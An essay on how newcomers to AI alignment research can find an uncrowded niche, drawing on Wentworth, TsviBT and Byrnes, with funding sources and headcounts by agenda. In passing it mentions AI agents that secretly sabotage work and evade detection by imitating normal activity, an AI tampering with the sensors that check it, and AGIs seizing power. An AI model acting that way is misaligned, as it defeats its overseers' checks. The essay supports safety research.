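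Amateur competence is another remedy. Perhaps nobody in the world is excellent at both architecture and teaching, in which case a brilliant architect who has learned a little about teaching might be among the best people for a problem that needs both. The second skill therefore takes much less time to learn than the arithmetic about world experts implies. A biologist with thousands of hours of experience may gain more from a week or two of learning to write grant applications than from another week or two of biology. Some work requires more than amateur skill. Screwtape, an amateur musician, could not write a good musical about the space race however much they learned about the Apollo missions.

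Some missing combinations are only a small loss. A consultant who combined probability theory, algorithms and business data replied that, without their work, a few big companies would have slightly less efficient algorithms. Screwtape's examples show that gaps exist, but not how much most of them matter.

### When AI models know many fields

The Riemann hypothesis, Wentworth's example of a problem for the very best, is no longer open. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reproduces the statement by the communities behind the proof-checking language Lean and its mathematical library certifying that the proof is correct.

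The proof required knowledge of far more number theory than one mathematician usually masters. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio described the argument as drawing on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, in early coverage collected in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

Alpöge still set the direction, which was to combine two quite different ideas from a simpler setting, according to a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He had worked with the model for months. Other results needed much less guidance. OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt, according to coverage collected by Torres. Anthropic reported that in an earlier project on a related problem, the person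 involved mostly sent Claude encouragement, such as "keep going". Claude found a new result, searched 54 papers to check that nobody had found it before, and recommended that a human number theorist validate it.

Models can already supply and combine knowledge from many parts of mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. They have been worse at making the answer understandable. Alpöge released 17 million lines of code and no readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". It also quotes Tao, who argued that mathematicians should put less emphasis on being first to prove a result and more on explaining it and finding the right proof. Understanding a proof and explaining it well are different skills, so people who have both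 may become more valuable. This advantage may not last either, since within five days researchers at Anthropic had produced a version of the proof with only 76,000 lines.

A generalist like Eva can lose her place on the frontier as models improve. Suppose that anyone using a model can work at level 5 or above in any field. The original Finn and Gita then score (8, 5) and (5, 8). Eva is still on the frontier, but at every weighting of the two skills, either Finn or Gita beats her. She wins only when the weaker skill limits the result or the problem demands at least 6 in both. If the model reaches level 7, Finn scores (8, 7), Gita (7, 8) and Eva (7, 7), and she is no longer on the frontier. The specialists gain more than Eva because their weaker skills started lower than hers.

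This assumes that a model can substitute for a missing skill, which is more plausible for knowledge than for experience, judgment or the trust of colleagues. Where the assumption holds, Eva loses her elbow room, but Screwtape's curse also weakens. Screwtape had already noted in 2024 that someone who wanted to design a card game could use an image generator for the prototype's artwork and no longer had to find an artist first.

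## Choosing an alignment problem on which few others can make progress

A rare combination of skills is of little use without an important problem that needs it. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), a guide for people who want to set their own research agenda, Wentworth explained how to look for such a problem in alignment. He had quit his job as a data scientist in late 2018 and received his first research grant about a year later. He thought the field suited independent researchers because nobody in it yet knew the right way to frame its problems.

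The guide quotes a story by the mathematician Richard Hamming, who joined the chemists' table at Bell Labs and asked what the important problems in their field were. A week or so later he asked which important problems they were working on. When he asked why they were working on anything else, they stopped welcoming him. Wentworth told newcomers to ask themselves what he calls the Hamming questions: which problems in alignment matter most, and how would they solve them? He thought newcomers' most common mistake was having no idea what was holding the field back.

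Together with the rest of his advice, this gives a procedure:

1. Write down the most important problems in alignment and how you would solve them.
2. List what you know that other people in the field don't.
3. Look for an important problem on which that knowledge suggests a new approach, or one that the field has missed.
4. Read enough to learn which approaches people have tried and why they failed.
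5. Publish the reasoning behind your plan, with examples, and ask researchers directly for comments.

The second and third steps apply the argument of Wentworth's 2019 essay. His own insights into agency, or how things come to pursue goals, drew on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. He also considered evolutionary biology and user interface design rich sources of insight. He warned that someone has probably already tried any idea that uses only the field's usual tools, which in 2021 meant programming, some machine learning and the blog Astral Codex Ten. An AI model can now do the first search in the fourth step.

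Wentworth thought it a very promising sign if the strategy behind existing work seems obviously wrong to a newcomer for reasons that most LessWrong readers would miss. TsviBT, who spent about a decade on the hardest parts of alignment, warns that newcomers who want to question assumptions often pick the easiest one, such as what AI should be aligned to, and so avoid learning what others have found out (*Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, 2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's. A newcomer's objection is more convincing if it rests on something specific from another field.

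### Who pays for unusual research

In 2021 Wentworth recommended the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks to humanity's future. His applications took about a day to write, and he usually had an answer within a month. He said the fund complained of having too few good projects to support. Applicants needed a convincing proposal, a reference from someone the fund's managers trusted, or public writing that showed they understood the problem. He expected most newcomers to rely on their writing.

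That advice is now out of date. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, published in December 2025, lists different funders for different kinds of unusual work. For mathematical research on learning agents, it lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving and two British public bodies, the research agency ARIA and the AI Security Institute. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* includes this kind of theory among the research areas of the institute's Alignment Project. The review still lists the Long-Term Future Fund under several other headings. A researcher starting in 2026 therefore has to find a funder interested in their particular problem. TsviBT warns that the most important problems are hard to explain and so attract less money, and suggests doing some easily explained work alongside them.

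### Counting the people on each agenda

Arb Research also estimated how many people work full-time on each research agenda. The table shows some of the largest and smallest agendas, with the number of papers and posts the review lists for each.

| Agenda | Aim | Full-time staff | Papers and posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Work out the computations inside a model | 100–200 | 33 |
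| Capability evaluations | Test what models can do | 100+ | 34 |
| Control | Get useful work safely from models that may be hostile | 5–50 | 22 |
| Natural abstractions | Explain how different minds can share concepts | 1–10 | 10 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | Prepare for AI that learns as the brain does | 1–5 | 6 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Define alignment mathematically | 3 | 6 |

One more person would barely change the number of people reverse engineering models, but could double the number working on natural abstractions, Wentworth's own subject. The newcomer would not necessarily achieve more there, because crowding also depends on how many good problems an agenda offers. Two hundred people with a thousand good problems are less crowded than three people with one. Popularity also does not establish an agenda's value, since an agenda may be popular because it works or because it is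 easy to fund.

The counts are also rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information and admitted that they mostly captured work that is easy to write papers about. The counts therefore tend to underrepresent the least visible work, which is where an unusual researcher might look for a niche. Staff at one organisation also complained that the review had invented titles for their papers.

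*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts people by organisation instead, and finds about 600 working full-time on technical AI safety, twice the author's estimate for 2022. The figures are the author's guesses, based on team pages, LinkedIn and publications. Each organisation gets a single category, so all 40 people counted at Anthropic are listed under interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. Wentworth is not listed. One commenter noticed that the author keeps revising past figures upward, and inferred that the true number might be 50–100% higher than the latest count, or 900 to 1,200. Arb Research counts more than 500 people in one area alone, adjusting models' behaviour through training, so the two counts clearly define safety work differently. Both can help a newcomer find who works near a possible niche, but neither is precise enough to rank agendas by how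 crowded they are.

### Why a niche is empty

A problem may have few people working on it because nobody noticed it, because those who tried got stuck, or because a solution would be useless. Wentworth gives no method for telling these cases apart, so most of the tests in the next table are suggestions that go beyond his advice. The exercise of proposing and breaking solutions comes from TsviBT.

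| Explanation | Sign | Cheap test |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked | Nobody can name an earlier attempt, and the approach needs knowledge that is rare in the field | Write two pages with a worked example, and ask three researchers on nearby problems for an earlier attempt or a fatal flaw |
| Too hard for those who tried | Several people stopped at the same obstacle | Propose and break five solutions, and see whether your knowledge gets any of them past the obstacle |
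| Not worth filling | Nobody can say what a solution would change | Imagine that you have the solution, write down what an AI developer would do differently, and ask one |

TsviBT recommends that beginners practise on complete plans for a safe and useful AGI, because someone who works on only one component can make it look solved by moving the difficulty into another. After breaking about five plans, TsviBT suggests, beginners should invent one or two more and break those, along with some from other researchers.

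Suppose Hana has spent ten years catching fraud at a bank and wants to catch AI agents that secretly sabotage their work. Researchers tell her that three groups tried to flag unusual behaviour and gave up because the agents learned to imitate normal work. If fraudsters at her bank also learned to imitate normal activity and she found a way to catch them, she has a reason to try where others stopped. But if the bank never solved that problem either, her experience gives her no advantage on the main obstacle.

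These tests can mislead. Wentworth notes that experienced researchers ignore most posts they don't find promising, partly because explaining why takes a lot of work, so silence doesn't show that an idea is new. They are much more likely to respond if asked directly. Asking what a developer would do differently is also a poor test of basic theory, which may take decades to become useful.

### Searching under the streetlight

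By December 2024, Wentworth believed that most of the field was avoiding its hardest problems. He had complained in *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022) that researchers commonly looked for "Clever Ways To Avoid Doing Hard Things". In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compared them to a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. He called this streetlighting, took it as given that most of the field was doing it, and tried to explain why.

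Wentworth imagines two recent graduates, Alice and Bob. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows even when its reports or the available sensors are misleading. After a few months, she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves into technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help people judge their claims. He produces some small results, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on anything likely to be holding alignment back.

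This selection could be strong. Suppose 100 newcomers divide evenly between a hard problem and an easy one, and after six months 10% of those on the hard problem and 80% of those on the easy one have results. If funders renew only the grants that produced results, 5 people stay on the hard problem and 40 on the easy one. Almost nine-tenths of those who remain work on the easy problem, though nobody has compared the value of the two. Wentworth acknowledges that the easy problem could still be the right one to work on.

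Wentworth thinks people also select problems this way in their own heads. His third character, Carol, realizes that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, and briefly wonders how to manage without reliable sensors. She can't see where to start, so she flinches and returns to something easier. Later she may say that she is making useful progress on a simpler version, or that future AI will solve the rest. He expects her to find another excuse if someone argues her out of the first.

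His remedy is to recruit people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc. He says such people often see a way into problems that look hopeless to others. He doesn't require a formal qualification, and has only an undergraduate degree himself. When a commenter doubted that raw intelligence was the obstacle, he replied that he mainly valued physicists because they know a lot of applied mathematics, which lets them spot analogies and borrow methods. This is close to his earlier advice about unusual knowledge, except that he now wanted to recruit people who had it and place them in a community mostly separate from the existing field.

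### Sound priorities or avoidance

Two LessWrong users who later reviewed the post disagreed about its value. One gave it a negative score, arguing that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a correct preference for problems on which people can make progress. Suppose a hard problem is worth 100 and an easy one 2, and a typical researcher has a 1% chance of solving the hard one in a year and a 60% chance of solving the easy one. The easy problem is the better choice because its expected value is 1.2, compared with 1 for the hard one. Someone whose knowledge raises their chance of solving the hard problem to 5% should choose it instead.

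Wentworth would reject the figure of 2. If Bob's results contribute nothing to solving alignment, then finishing them more often doesn't help. The disagreement is about whether easier results are valuable in themselves or as steps toward harder ones. In the comments on the post, one researcher recalled that many experts had dismissed scaling up language models as superficial. Wentworth accepted that interpretability might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as he expected. Another commenter pointed out that theorists don't agree on which problems are the hard ones, so a researcher who refuses to turn to easier problems may spend years on the wrong one.

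The negative reviewer also said that Wentworth was wrong to describe newcomers as mostly ordinary science and engineering undergraduates recruited through effective altruism clubs. A commenter's figures for the MATS fellowship contradict his description, at least for that programme. Only about 20% of its recent participants were undergraduates, and about half were working professionals. The figures don't show how many participants know as much mathematics as a physics postdoc, which is the part of his claim that matters most for his remedy.

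The second reviewer found the account of flinching insightful and scored the post positively, but disagreed that everyone should confront the central problem directly. The reviewer argued that people with good research taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, and that the field might do better to aim for deep scientific understanding than to try to solve one big problem.

Evidence could settle parts of this dispute. Wentworth judges a result partly by whether it will still be relevant once the rest of the problem is solved and circumstances have changed. Researchers could check how many safety methods developed on 2023 models still work on 2026 models. If most do, prioritizing by tractability looks sounder, but if researchers have to start again with each generation, Wentworth's complaint looks stronger. To test his remedy, a funder could give physicists, machine learning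 engineers and recent graduates the same hard problem and two years of support, then ask judges who don't know their backgrounds to compare the results. Wentworth relied instead on his own experience of people at events such as ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. Historians of the field could also check whether its most useful ideas came from people who set out to solve alignment or from people who were simply curious.

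These comparisons all need judges who agree on what counts as progress, and much of the dispute between Wentworth and his critics is about that question. Until the comparisons can be made, a newcomer has more reason to try a hard problem if they can name a tool that earlier researchers lacked.

### A physicist between fields

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, is a useful example because he has written about his reasons and his difficulties. From 2015 to 2021 he worked at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe that had to work in the sun's outer atmosphere. He did not work on those projects, but he learned how his colleagues made them reliable. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026), he linked to Wentworth's 2019 essay and called himself plausibly among the "Pareto Best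 In The World" at understanding both that kind of engineering and AGI safety.

Byrnes was answering Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had argued that safety researchers were foolish to reject the practices of other engineering fields and who wanted them to write hundreds of pages specifying how AI should behave. Byrnes explains that engineers first establish exactly what a device should do and in what conditions. They then model how its parts determine its performance, and take enough measurements in tests to show whether anything is missing from the model.

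Byrnes argues that the first step breaks down for an AGI that could found and run a company like Amazon. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because nobody had invented one. But he thinks the deep understanding behind these practices is still essential. The probe's sensor had to work the first time it entered the sun's atmosphere, and AGIs will have to behave well the first time they have a chance to seize power. Byrnes says he doesn't know how to reach that understanding.

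Some commenters thought engineering had more to offer. One suggested making models extremely reliable at narrow tasks. Byrnes replied that a car tested only on a warm, dry indoor track may fail in cold rain. Another commenter recommended the methods of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in which engineers specify the outcomes to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, without having to describe everything the system should do. This approach partly answers Byrnes's point about Amazon, though he had already argued that nobody knows how to make an AGI reliably obey even a simple prohibition.

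Byrnes shared this niche with others. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, had already applied lessons from systems such as aircraft flight control to AI safety frameworks. A reliability engineer from the oil and chemicals industry covered similar ground in MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025). These authors probably know more than Byrnes about safety engineering and less about alignment, so all of them could be on the frontier, with limited elbow room. His combination of skills helped him explain where the comparison between the fields fails but did not give him a solution.

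Byrnes's main research is in a much less crowded area. He studies how to align a future AI that learns as the human brain does, drawing on neuroscience that he spent years learning from textbooks. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists him as the only entry in that category. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he argues that nobody knows what form AGI will take, so researchers should prepare for several, and far fewer people work on this one than on language models. He also guesses that language models will stop improving before they reach AGI. The rapid gains that OpenAI measured in its agents during 2026 show no sign of such a stop, but his first reason requires only a reasonable chance that brain-like AI will matter.

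He also has a use in mind for a solution. Developers of such an AI would have to write a reward function, the part of the program that scores its behaviour during learning. He wants them to find workable ideas in the literature when their own attempts become dangerous. So far he has two broad plans. One would give the AI particular desires directly, but he worries that these may not survive as it keeps learning. The other would base its reward function on human social instincts, which may work well only in beings that live at human speed among others of similar power. He thinks both plans have severe problems and may be impossible to fix.

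Byrnes has also resisted the temptation that Wentworth describes. He compared his neuroscience research in 2024 to zipping down a street, and his alignment work in 2025 to wading through waist-deep mud. Neuroscience was easier because it had plenty of experimental evidence and its questions were certain to have answers. He switched because he expected alignment to matter more, and kept up his spirits by listing what he had learned since the previous year. The Astera Institute and its backer Jed McCaleb have supported him since August 2022, so he has had far longer than Alice's few months.

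His record also offers some support for following curiosity. In January 2025, after reading a book about the genetics of human differences over the holidays, he spent a week on the subject. It had no obvious connection with alignment, but by the end of the year he said the week had "borne a lot of fruit".
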